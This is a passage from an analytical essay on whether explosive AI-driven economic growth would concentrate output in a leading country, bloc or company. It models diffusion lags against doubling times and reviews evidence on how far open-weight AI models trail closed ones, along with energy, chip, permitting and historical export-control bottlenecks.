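Suppose the leader's last two doublings took four years and two years, and the next will take one. A follower six years behind is two doublings behind, so the leader is four times as large, and the formula gives 1 + 6/2 = 4. With the current doubling time of one year, the constant-growth formula, 2^(D/T), would give 64, which would be right only if the leader had already been doubling every year for six years.

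The next table keeps the lag at six years and lets the leader's doubling time shrink.

| Leader's next doubling takes | Actual size ratio | Ratio from 2^(D/T) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.75 | 2.8 |
| 2 years | 2.5 | 8 |
| 1 year | 4 | 64 |
| 6 months | 7 | 4,096 |
| 1 month | 37 | about 5 × 10^21 |

The gap grows without limit as the doubling time approaches zero, but far more slowly than the doubling time late in the acceleration would suggest. Davidson gives the example of a country 14 years ahead, which has a 128-fold lead once output doubles every two years. If both economies followed the curve in his essay, the lead at that point would be only 4.5-fold, and it would reach 128-fold when output doubled about every 20 days. His figure is correct if growth accelerates until output doubles every two years, then holds that pace for at least 14 years.

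Growth may also accelerate less sharply than in Davidson's equation. In Roodman's notation the equation has B = 1, while his estimate from history was 0.55. For any B above zero, the leader is larger by a factor of

(1 + (1 − 2^(−B)) × D/T)^(1/B).

With B = 0.55, a lag of six years and a next doubling of one year, the ratio is 6.9. As B approaches zero, growth becomes exponential and the ratio approaches 64. So for the same lag and current doubling time, a leader has gained more if its growth has been steady than if it has only recently become fast.

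### Why the largest trading bloc would win

In Davidson's equation, a larger economy extends its lead even over rivals that start on the same day. If one country is 50 percent larger than another and they neither trade nor share technology, the larger one grows 50 percent faster, and the difference in growth rates widens over time.

The amount by which the size ratio exceeds one grows in proportion to the leader's output. A country that starts 1.5 times as large as its rival has an excess of 0.5. Once its output has grown tenfold, the excess is 5 and it is six times as large as its rival. A tiny initial advantage therefore becomes overwhelming eventually, but this may require an enormous amount of growth.

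Under the same equation, a leading country with less than half of world output would fall behind if it stopped trading while the others traded freely with one another. If the United States did this with 25 percent of world output, the combined output of the other countries would at first grow three times as fast as American output. American output would have risen by only half by the time theirs reached infinity in the equation.

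Davidson doubts that a country with less than 50 percent of the world economy could bargain its way above that share, because without a deal its share would shrink towards zero. He also thinks the natural bargain would leave every country's share unchanged, and points out that a century of trade has not given the United States most of the world's output.

Davidson thinks a lead in AI could still raise the United States' share above half of world output, but a gain like Britain's after it began to industrialise would not be enough.

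A bloc of the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia could start with just over half of world output, since Davidson's figures for them add up to 50.5 percent. But such a thin majority would give the bloc little advantage, as the table shows. The table assumes that both sides begin accelerating at the same time and don't trade with each other.

| Bloc's starting share | Growth in its own output before it holds 90% of world output |
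|---|---|
| 50.5% | about 400-fold |
| 55% | 36-fold |
| 60% | 16-fold |
| 70% | 6-fold |

The allies would have to grow about 400-fold to turn their majority into dominance, and losing one medium-sized member would put them in the minority. A head start of even one doubling over the rest of the world would raise their share from 50.5 percent to 67 percent, and about eightfold growth would then be enough.

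Members of a winning bloc would also have reason to worry about each other. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them combine to outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the winners can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first group. Davidson replies that a shared ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together, that AI might help its members make binding commitments, and that a single country has a government to prevent it from splitting. The last reply seems the strongest, because allied governments have no authority above them to enforce their commitments.

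### Could a leader do without foreign suppliers?

Davidson's equation treats output as a single good, but an economy needs thousands of different goods, and no country makes all of them. For example, the United States would have to recreate the work of ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the finest circuits, before it could make advanced chips alone.

Davidson accepts that a sudden break in trade would be costly but doesn't think it would stop the United States from outgrowing the followers. If the United States already had more than half of world output, all trade with it stopped, and output everywhere fell to a third of its previous level, it would still have more than half and so would outgrow the others. Because it could survive a break, it might be able to avoid one by negotiating a trade deal that preserved its advantage. It could also replace foreign suppliers gradually, so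 that its growth slowed for a while but its output never fell. In an economy that doubles every year or faster, it would soon recover the loss.

The weak point is the assumption that every country would lose the same share of its output. The United States would lose all its trading partners, while each of the others would lose only one. Suppose the United States starts with 60 percent of world output, its output falls to a third of its former level, and the other countries' output falls to half. Each side then produces 20 percent of the original world output, so the United States is no longer ahead.

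Gradual replacement is more convincing, because the leader could keep buying whatever it couldn't yet make. But it takes time, and foreign companies could use that trade to learn the leader's technology in the meantime. Davidson thinks a leader could prevent this only with a large and coordinated effort.

### What happens when growth stops?

Accelerating growth has to end eventually, and followers would then catch up. If a leader were two years ahead and its doubling time had fallen to one month, it would be 13 times as large as an otherwise identical follower. If the leader's growth then stopped, the follower would close the gap in two years.

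A leader may also reach the limit before completing all the doublings that its lag allows. According to the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the world uses about 18 terawatts of power, and solar panels covering all its land could supply about 6,000. That leaves room for 8.4 doublings if output needs energy in the same proportion as today. A two-year lag with monthly doublings would allow 24 doublings, but the leader could complete only eight or nine, even with all the planet's land. The bloc with 50.5 percent would also be close to the limit by the time it held 90 percent of world output, because the world economy would have grown about 220-fold.

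Capturing all of the sun's energy would raise the limit by about 30 doublings, and a country with a temporary lead could make its advantage last by claiming most of that energy. If a country with 90 percent of world output claimed 90 percent of the solar system's resources, the others together would have only a tenth of the energy, even if they later matched its technology. Davidson mentions that a leader might also claim the high seas and patents, but these are worth far less.

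A country with 60 percent of world output might get only 60 percent of the resources in space, particularly if other countries understood what was at stake and resisted. Davidson suggests the leader might get more if arriving first gave it a large advantage, or if it could convincingly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty. Either way, a leader two years ahead has at most two years after its growth stops to reach space before the followers are just as able to make claims.

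### Could one company do it?

Davidson thinks a single company outgrowing the world is unlikely but "strikingly plausible". The company would need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by automating its research before anyone else, and then protect that monopoly by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable regulation or sabotaging its rivals. As AI came to do most of the world's thinking, the company would control nearly all of that work.

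The company would still have hardly any factories. Even spending $1 trillion a year, more than the US government spends on physical capital, it could never buy a majority of the world's capital. It would need capital that builds more of itself. In Davidson's example, $1 trillion of capital must double nine times to exceed the world's $400 trillion, and it must do so before a rival develops comparable AI.

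Nine doublings would take nine years at one year each. At Binder's range of four to eight months for redesigned factories, they would take three to six years, provided the company reinvests everything. To fit into the nine months that Davidson allows, they would have to happen monthly, which is close to the slower end of Binder's physical limit for solar power.

Davidson originally bet against this because he was thinking of factories just after human-level AI. He later decided that the relevant moment was the end of the burst of software progress that might follow, when the company would have far better AI to design its robots. He then thought success was more plausible.

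Acceleration would also help. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, down to a minimum of ten days, nine doublings take about nine months. The company would not need to double monthly at the start, but by the fifth doubling it would have to grow at the fastest rate that Binder's energy calculation allows.

A company can more easily than a country refuse sales that would help others catch up, but it has less room for error if growth accelerates. If it finished only eight doublings before its rivals obtained equally good AI, it would have only 39 percent of the world's capital. If the others traded freely with each other and output were proportional to capital, they would be the larger bloc and grow faster. After another tenfold increase in their output, they would be more than six times the company's size.

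## How fast does copyable AI software spread?

A trained AI model is a computer file, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, at about a trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the file takes a little over two hours to download on a one-gigabit connection. Even if the economy doubled every week, that would be about a hundredth of the doubling time, so a follower who started when the download finished would be only about 1 percent behind the leader.

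The simplest objection to the idea that AI-driven growth would stay local is that AI software can be copied. A country that wanted mechanical spindles had to buy or build every machine, and a typical country waited 117 years for its first ones. A copied model works exactly as well as the original and can answer questions about how to use it. It may not need special equipment either. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best AI from a year or less before. If the diffusion lag D is close to zero, then its ratio to the doubling time, D/T, is also close to zero, however fast the leader grows.

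The objection is right about models whose owners publish them. But the leading American companies keep their best models closed, so customers can use them over the internet but can't download them. A follower that wants its own copy has to wait until someone else builds an equally good model and publishes it. So far this wait has lasted months, though imitation and theft can shorten it and secrecy can lengthen it.

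### Measuring the lag in months

Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones, using an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis that gives each model a single score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 points, and the best closed model on sale, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. To express this 31-point gap in time, Raschka looked for the first day on which a closed model had reached 337. That was about 1 September, so Kimi was 93 days behind.

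The lag depends on the day it is measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's parameters on 4 November. It has since grown by one day every day because nobody has published a better open-weight model, and it will drop suddenly when somebody does. The lag also depends on what counts as arrival. Moonshot began selling access to the model on 23 October, as Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and the lag on that date was 52 days.

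This kind of lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. If a new growth mode begins once AI passes some level of ability, the lag is a reasonable estimate of D, provided followers reach that level about as long after the leader as they reached earlier levels.

### Why the estimates disagree

Epoch AI measures the gap with its own index, which combines many benchmarks. Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), run their own tests. AISI published its results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, covers 17 benchmarks, eight of them private.

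| Measured by | Comparison | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, 2023 to October 2025 | 3 to 3.5 |
| Epoch AI | The same, January to May 2026 | 4 |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models since 2023 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, public tests | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | The same, private tests | 8 to 10 |
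| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, April 2026 | 8 |
| AISI | Open and closed models in cybersecurity, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | The same, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka | Best open-weight model, December 2026 | 3 |

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as catching up. Index scores have margins of error, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. Its 2026 analysis counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the gap was six months instead of four. The increase from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026 is smaller than this two-month difference, so it is weak evidence that the gap is widening.

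Developers can also prepare for tests they have seen. On the benchmarks that the Chinese company DeepSeek chose to report, its V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old. CAISI chose its tests without looking at the results and included two that were not public. Across all of CAISI's tests, V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. Epoch AI thinks its own estimate may be too low for the same reason.

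CAISI's method gives an idea of how much eight months can matter. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance that the model solves the task is

1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

CAISI reports ability on a scale where each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, then a new American model, scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. This difference doesn't show up on easy tests, such as three mathematics contests on which both models scored at least 96 percent. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and V4 Pro scored 44 percent.

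The gap also differs between abilities, so three assessments of Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, can look contradictory when all of them could easily be right. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat the top American models in tests of front-end coding, which is building the parts of a website that visitors see. By Raschka's measure, it was 95 days behind when its parameters were released. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it significantly below the newest frontier models in joint cybersecurity tests.

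The gap between open-weight and closed models is the better guide to when a follower can use an ability, while the gap between countries better indicates when it can build that ability itself. In mid-2024 Epoch AI rated Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, level with the best closed model, so for a while there was no open-weight gap. Chinese developers had only just passed GPT-4, 14 months after its release, but anyone in China could download Llama.

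These gaps have no clear trend to extrapolate. AISI's range for cybersecurity fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026, but Epoch AI's later figure of 6–7 months is near the top of the new range. In June 2026, Dborin, in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extrapolated the trend in one popular index to a gap of zero on that date, but also found that the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka put the gap at 93 days.

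### Renting a model and owning one

Followers don't always need their own copy of a model. People almost everywhere could use ChatGPT within days of its release, and a factory in Germany can rent the best American model on the same day as a factory in Ohio. If the question is where production happens, the software lag can therefore be days instead of months, which makes the copyability objection stronger than it looks from the open-weight figures.

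However, a customer can rent a model only for as long as its owner permits. AISI notes that the developer of a closed model can control who uses it or withdraw it, but permanently loses both options by publishing the parameters. A country could build its industry around a rented model and then lose access, or the owner could raise the price until most of the profit went abroad. The open-weight gap is best understood as the wait a follower would face if the leader stopped selling access.

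Even that wait depends on some company continuing to publish its model weights. Nearly all the leading Chinese models were open-weight when Epoch AI compared them with American ones, but it lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as available only through an online service. If Moonshot and its rivals also withheld their weights, China might stay as close to the frontier as before while every country without a strong AI company fell further behind.

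A company can also use its best model without selling it. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and Epoch AI adds that they sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Public comparisons miss this period of private use. Suppose a leader uses a model internally for five months before selling it, and an equally good open-weight model appears four months after sales begin. The public gap is four months, but a follower who waited for the open-weight model is nine months behind.

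Other errors make the gap look larger than it is. AISI did little to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimates them slightly. In October 2025, Epoch AI thought the latest gap was overstated because it didn't yet have enough results for the newest open-weight models. These errors are probably small compared with several months of private use, so the public figures are more likely to understate the leader's advantage than to exaggerate it.

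### Equal scores and unequal use

Economic growth depends on what people do with a model, and benchmarks are a poor guide to that. When DeepSeek's R1 came out in January 2025, it was 130 days behind the frontier by Raschka's measure. According to SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, R1 never saw economically valuable use, but two open-weight models from 2026, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, did. If that is right, using R1's 130 days as D would have predicted the benefit to followers more than a year too early.

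Long tasks may explain part of the difference, because most jobs consist of many steps. AISI tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and found it about as good as closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had it attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence, because it has fewer tests of this kind and can't tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

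Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from the evaluation group METR to estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones. The data measure the length of the tasks that models can complete, based on how long the tasks take people. Mozilla estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and that open models are 4.4 months behind. The lag formula, applied to ability instead of output, gives a gap of 4.4/5.5 = 0.8 doublings, so closed models can handle tasks 2^0.8 = 1.74 times as long. Mozilla considers either kind of model good enough for any task that takes less than about eight hours.

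Whether followers need the newest model therefore depends on the work. The newsletter Interconnects argues that closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, while open ones make tasks very cheap once they can do them. AISI's cost figures fit this. On tasks that both models always solved, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the later DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. In a comment beneath *How far behind are open models*, a developer with access to a stronger closed model says they sometimes choose a small open one, partly because having to supervise it more closely helps them keep understanding the code. If fast growth needs only a fixed level of ability, such as enough skill to run a factory's robots, cheap copies a few months later could be enough to start it elsewhere.

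But the most valuable work may keep moving to the newest models, and the companies that own those models may learn from it. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. Open-weight developers often don't see how people use their models, because users run them on their own computers.

People also differ in how much they use AI, even when they can get it almost instantly. In early 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT appeared, Microsoft put AI use at 27.5 percent in the Global North, roughly the rich countries, and 15.4 percent in the Global South. The second figure is 56 percent of the first, close to the 53 percent that Fink and colleagues found for how heavily developing economies used older technologies. The measures aren't identical, since Microsoft's figures don't show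 how much people produced with AI.

If the output from AI were proportional to its use, a follower with 56 percent of the leader's use would be 0.84 of a doubling behind even with no lag. That gap is equivalent to starting ten months late in an economy that doubles every year, or 25 days late in one that doubles every month. Unequal use could therefore matter more than the software lag if growth is moderately fast, and much less if growth is extremely fast.

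### How many doublings fit into the lag?

The gap on public tests is roughly four months. The average gap between China and the United States is seven months, which is close to several results from more demanding tests. The table shows how much each lag would benefit a leader that starts with a quarter of world output. It assumes that growth begins as soon as a country has the software, with no wait for chips, power or factories, and it ignores old-mode growth during the lag.

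| Leader's doubling time | D/T for a 4-month lag | Relative gain | Final share | D/T for a 7-month lag | Relative gain | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 0.01 | 1.01 times | 25% | 0.02 | 1.01 times | 25% |
| 1 year | 0.33 | 1.3 times | 30% | 0.58 | 1.5 times | 33% |
| 6 months | 0.67 | 1.6 times | 35% | 1.2 | 2.2 times | 43% |
| 1 month | 4 | 16 times | 84% | 7 | 128 times | 98% |

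At a doubling time of one year, the objection largely succeeds. The leader gains a good deal, but most production still takes place elsewhere, even with a lag of 14 months, the longest that Epoch AI found between the United States and China. A lag that long would raise the leader's share to 43 percent.

To reach half of world output during a seven-month lag, the leader would have to double its output at least every 4.4 months, or every two and a half months if the lag were four months. Binder's range of doubling times for redesigned factories was four to eight months, so only the seven-month lag could be long enough, and only just, at the fast end of that range. A single company that started with 0.1 percent of world output would have only 11 percent after seven monthly doublings.

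The bottom row applies a lag measured today to a hypothetical economy that doubles every month. Researchers measured all these gaps while world output took around 20 years to double, and a shift to monthly doubling would probably also change how fast AI developers work. If AI's limit on task length also began to double every month, and open models stayed 0.8 of a doubling behind, their lag would fall from 4.4 months to 24 days. The leader would then gain a factor of 1.7, compared with 21 if the lag stayed at 4.4 months.

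The lag would shrink like this only if followers' research kept pace. Open-weight models would help by giving followers AI researchers only a few months out of date. But in a transition as rapid as the one in *AI 2027*, if research sped up at a steady rate, a follower using AI from four months earlier would work at about a twentieth of the leader's speed.

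## What slows the parts of an AI economy that cannot be copied?

A country that downloads a good AI model still needs chips to run it, electricity for the chips, factories and robots for it to direct, people who can set them up, and permission to build. Suppose the model arrives after four months, the chips after a year and a power connection after four years. If the country orders everything at once, its fast growth starts after four years, and getting the model instantly wouldn't make it start sooner. If the country also needs a two-year permit before it can apply for power, fast growth starts after six years.

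The diffusion lag D therefore depends on the slowest input that a country can't import, replace or do without. A country without chip plants can buy chips as long as someone will sell them, but it has to issue its own building permits. D measures only how much longer the follower waits than the leader. If both countries apply for power on the same day and wait four years, the lag is zero.

### Electricity, turbines and memory chips

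The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, roughly twice what they used in 2025 (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). Together, 93 large data centres built for AI would need around 50 gigawatts (Morales, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, 2026), about as much as Britain uses at its peak (东方财富网, *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负*, 2026). In some of the main growth markets, the planned data centres would need more power than everyone there now uses at peak times.

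Many of these projects are waiting to connect to the grid. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* counts more than 2,500 gigawatts of stalled projects worldwide, including solar farms, batteries and data centres. Electrek reports that in some markets developers wait years for a decision. But the IEA thinks that better grid equipment and more flexible connection rules could let up to 1,600 gigawatts connect in the near term. If so, up to almost two thirds of the queue could connect without waiting for major new power lines, and a government could shorten the lag considerably by changing its rules.

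American developers are trying to avoid the queue for grid connections by generating their own power. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists 47 gigawatts of planned gas projects at US data centres. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, developers have started clearing land or building at about a fifth of the projects, and on-site gas might supply 15 to 27 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. To have reliable power without the grid, a data centre needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than it uses. Gas turbines are also scarce because orders rose 70 percent in 2025, so the IEA doubts that this route is faster.

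The IEA expects a shortage of the fast memory used in AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027. Better AI might not shorten such delays much. In the comments on his Forethought essay, Davidson argued that even a company with far better AI would need months to replace the chip-equipment maker ASML, because ASML built its factories with many years of its suppliers' output.

New computing capacity is also going to only a few places. BusinessGhana's *Data centers now attract more investment than finding new oil supplies* describes an earlier IEA forecast that half of the growth in data centres' electricity demand will be in the United States and most of the rest in Europe and China. The American share of this growth is about twice the country's share of world output. Most other countries would have to rent computers abroad or wait to build their own.

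Electricity limits AI less strictly than it limits steelmaking, because the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. At that rate, if power supplies stayed the same, a country with a tenth of the leader's electricity could do as much of a given task as the leader could a year earlier. But the IEA also finds that newer uses, such as AI agents and video generation, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as simple text. A country with little electricity could therefore catch up quickly on older tasks but still lack enough electricity for newer ones.

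### Fifty years to spread across one country

Skills can spread slowly even within a single country. In *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2024) identified 1,286 new technologies by searching US patents for technical phrases that did not exist before 1970. They then found 51 million job advertisements from 2010 to 2019 that mentioned these technologies.

Researchers identified the most economically important technologies by counting how often company executives discussed each one with investors. Of the most discussed technologies, 56 percent came from two areas, Silicon Valley and the Northeast Corridor, which includes Boston, New York, Philadelphia and Washington.

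Hiring gradually spread to other places. The geographic concentration of jobs fell by 18.5 percent in the first decade after a technology emerged, from which Kalyani and colleagues infer that the jobs would take more than 50 years to disperse fully. If concentration kept falling by the same amount each decade, it would reach zero after 54 years. But if it fell each decade by 18.5 percent of what remained, more than a third would be left after 50 years.

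Fifty years would be far too long an estimate of D, because a city might start using a technology after three years and still have less than its share of the jobs after forty. The study is better evidence about adoption intensity than about D. It also covers only one country, whose cities share a currency, a language and a federal government, so delays between countries could be longer.

Jobs using a technology spread much faster than jobs researching, developing or producing it. The places that pioneered a technology keep a disproportionate share of its high-skill jobs for about four decades. Less skilled workers could take on more of the jobs as the technologies became standardised, which seems to have mattered more than training and experience.

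AI could shorten this delay by doing the work of scarce engineers, since one model can run in a thousand factories at once. Places that use the technology would benefit more than places that hope to develop it, especially if the leading companies keep their best models to themselves.

### Robots where wages are low

In some countries, the technology could arrive long before anyone has a reason to buy it. In his 2026 analysis for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, Latham-Proença imagines a robot that costs $50,000 a year and does one worker's job. An employer in Seattle who pays a worker $65,000 would save $15,000 a year by buying the robot, but an employer in Lilongwe, Malawi, who pays $2,000 would lose $48,000.

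The Seattle wage is about 32 times the Lilongwe wage, and a robot's cost must halve five times to fall by a factor of 32. If the cost halves every three years and wages stay the same, the robot becomes worth buying in Lilongwe 15 years after it does in Seattle.

Latham-Proença gives several other reasons for delay. Rich countries do more office work, which AI will probably automate before physical work. Poor countries also pay more to borrow, and many lack managers who can reorganise a company. Carmakers in China can add a new robot to an existing production line, but Zambia has no car factories to put one in.

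His central estimate of the lag is ten years, although poor countries got the internet only about six years after rich ones. He chose the longer figure because a country can have a technology without using it much in production. Even smartphones, which are much cheaper than industrial robots, took about 15 years to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa.

Latham-Proença estimates that each year cut from this lag would be worth $42.6 trillion in present-value income to the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China, more than a third of the world's yearly output. He assumes 18 percent yearly growth, and the estimate would be far smaller at the growth rates most economists expect.

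Wage differences matter much less for who would produce most of the world's output. A German employer who pays nearly as much as an American one would want the same robot at nearly the same time. Latham-Proença counts China among the leading economies because it is already automating its factories quickly. Malawi might wait 15 years, but the leader's share of world output depends mainly on large economies that have good reasons to automate much sooner.

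### Does flexible law beat an early start?

Hanson thinks key inputs and strong demand matter more than having invented the technology, and in *Flexible Law Wins* he expects both to favour balanced and prosperous economies. China fits this argument fairly well. Its models have been about seven months behind American ones on average, but the IEA describes it as particularly focused on applying AI across the economy. The IEA also notes that some data-centre technologies depend on critical inputs from a few producers, notably China. If fast growth depends more on factories than on the newest model, China could start growing fast before the country with the best AI does.

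Hanson thinks legal flexibility may matter even more. He expects the advantage to go to places where new companies can just act, or can persuade a few decision-makers to change the rules and keep them changed. Announcements that a government could easily reverse or fail to enforce would not be enough. One reader objected that a promise never to change the new rules is itself inflexible.

Hanson also suggests that places that make policy locally might do well, because local policy is easier to change. In a small test of this idea on 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted across ten states. Local policy proved easy to change, but the changes made building harder.

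These votes support Hanson's view that permission can be scarce even where the technology began. They are much weaker evidence that growth will move abroad. Measures like these probably reach the ballot mostly where opponents have already organised, and a developer who loses in one county can apply in the next. The industry won one of the votes, in Harwood, North Dakota. A company building at a single site needs only one willing town, but an economy that doubled every year would need twice as many new sites each year as the year before.

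Local control might therefore help a new industry start but later keep it from growing. Where a national government decides, a single decision can block the industry everywhere or open the whole country to it.

Latham-Proença considered whether weaker regulation could help poor countries catch up. He expects competition between the United States, China and Europe to push all three towards looser rules. Even if rich democracies did regulate AI heavily, he thinks the Gulf states or countries such as Russia, which could afford the machines, would be better placed to benefit than the poorest countries.

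### Who would build the new machines?

Davidson expects production to spread abroad by default, even if the United States has a big lead in AI. Most of the workers, factories and raw materials that AI could make more productive are in other countries. American AI companies would compete to sell their services to those factories, as in his German example. A government ban on such sales would cost the companies a lot of revenue and might send their customers to Chinese rivals.

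Forethought's essay adds that this pattern could sustain itself. If the first robots are spread around the world, they will build the next generation in the same places. The lag for production would then be close to zero, and the United States would keep roughly its current quarter of world output however fast the economy doubled.

This argument is good on where growth would start but weaker on where it would continue. If the world's stock of machines doubles every year, at least half of them are less than a year old, so their owners choose a location for that half each year. If cheap energy, looser laws or fear of imitation made them prefer one country, the original location of the factories would soon hardly matter.

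The American hiring data also give some reason for doubt, since jobs producing new technologies stayed near the places that pioneered them. But data from one country would not include any factories that companies built abroad, which are what Davidson has in mind.

Profits may stay concentrated even if production spreads to other countries. Suppose the United States produces 25 percent of world output. If American companies received a third of the income from production abroad, Americans would have half of the world's income, although three quarters of production would still be abroad. If foreign governments taxed that income at 30 percent, the companies would need nearly half of it before tax to reach the same result. Davidson leaves open whether they could take that much, and whether they might eventually buy most of the world's factories as well.

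Foreign companies would have some bargaining power. Davidson suggested in the comments that if one AI company demanded too much, ASML could wait six months and make a deal with the next company to develop equally good AI. Kokotajlo replied that the leading AI company could try to buy ASML, hire away its staff or pay its suppliers to work for the AI company instead. He also expected the leading company to keep its best AI and machines and sell only the second best, so other countries might not be able to buy what they needed to catch up.

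If the economy doubled every year, the leader might accept a delay of several months to avoid relying on ASML and keep more of the profit. If it doubled every month, a six-month delay would mean missing six doublings, and the leader might do better to give ASML a large share of the profit.

### Can a long lag go with a very short doubling time?

Suppose physical bottlenecks delay the followers by 15 years, the average lag Fink and colleagues reported for recent technologies. If the leader's output doubles every seven years, the ratio D/T is about 2, and the leader's size relative to the others grows 4.4-fold. If output doubles every year, the ratio is 15, and the leader's relative size grows about 33,000-fold.

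But a leader that has to wait 15 years for each new power plant can't double its output every year. Binder's equation for a single industry, g = (1 − a)/k − d, makes it possible to estimate how much such waits slow it down. As before, a stands for the output that production uses up, k for the equipment it needs and d for wear. Now suppose that L years pass between paying for new equipment and using it. The equipment that starts work today was paid for by the smaller economy of L years ago, so the growth rate g falls to

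g = ((1 − a)/k) × e^(−gL) − d.

The table uses the values from the earlier example, a = 0.5, k = 0.75 and d = 0.1. It assumes that followers must go through the same L-year wait once before they can begin, so they start L years after the leader (D = L). The leader starts with a quarter of world output, and the others don't grow while they wait.

| Wait for new equipment, and lag | Leader's doubling time | D/T | Leader's final share |
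|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 years | 0 | 25% |
| 1 year | 1.9 years | 0.5 | 32% |
| 3 years | 3.0 years | 1.0 | 40% |
| 5 years | 3.9 years | 1.3 | 45% |
| 10 years | 6.1 years | 1.6 | 51% |
| 15 years | 8.1 years | 1.8 | 55% |

With a 15-year wait, the leader's doubling time is about eight years, so the ratio of the wait to the doubling time is 1.8 rather than 15. However long the wait, this ratio can't exceed log2((1 − a)/(kd)), which is 2.7 with these values. Even with a shared bottleneck, the leader can still produce a narrow majority of the world's output, but only if the wait is about ten years or more.

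Most of the shortages the IEA describes are of this shared kind. American developers also wait for grid connections, turbines and memory chips, so these shortages are better evidence of a longer doubling time (T) than of a longer diffusion lag (D). The capacity of the most advanced AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months, a doubling time of less than a year. The IEA expects electricity use by AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030, a doubling time of about three years. The two figures measure different things, but the IEA does say that bottlenecks have made faster near-term growth less likely.

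Shared shortages can still increase the lag if the leading country gets supplies first. If a factory can make only 100 turbines a year and American buyers outbid everyone else for 90 of them, the shortage slows the United States a little and other countries a lot.

A long lag can most easily coexist with a short doubling time when followers need something the leader already has. Suppose a country needs 15 years to train engineers, find suppliers and learn to make advanced chips, while the leader can build another chip plant in one year. The leader did this slow work before the race began and doesn't have to repeat it. The same applies when a country spends years changing its laws while its rival already has permission to build.

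Even then, a country that can't make chips may be able to buy them. It would face the full 15-year lag only if it couldn't get enough from abroad.

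## Can a leading country lengthen the lag on purpose?

Britain spent more than a century trying to keep its industrial technology at home. Jeremy (1973), in *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, counts ten major laws between 1695 and 1799 against the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery. The laws covered trades including textiles, metalwork, clocks, glass, pottery and mining. An Irish act of 1785 set a penalty of £500 and a year in prison for persuading textile workers to emigrate.

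Parliament let skilled workers leave freely from the mid-1820s but kept some controls on machinery until 1843. By then, according to Jeremy's *Damming the Flood* (1977), the policy had become increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce.

Skilled workers and smugglers evaded the laws. Samuel Slater, who had trained in a Derbyshire cotton mill, read in a newspaper that Pennsylvania was paying to encourage manufacturing. He sailed to New York at 21, claiming to be a farmer, and by 1793 he was running a mill in New England. According to the blog post *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, smugglers loaded heavy machines at major ports and could buy insurance against discovery. *Industrial Policy and the Great Divergence* (Juhász and Steinwender, 2023) describes how the French government sometimes paid British artisans who moved to France.

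Machines were often useless without people who knew how to assemble and run them. In 1783 someone shipped a spinning mule to Philadelphia, where the mechanic Joseph Hague failed to put it together. Forty years later the Manchester millwright William Fairbairn told Parliament that the French had obtained English machines but couldn't get them to work. London engineers disagreed and thought the French needed only drawings.

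### How much did the bans delay?

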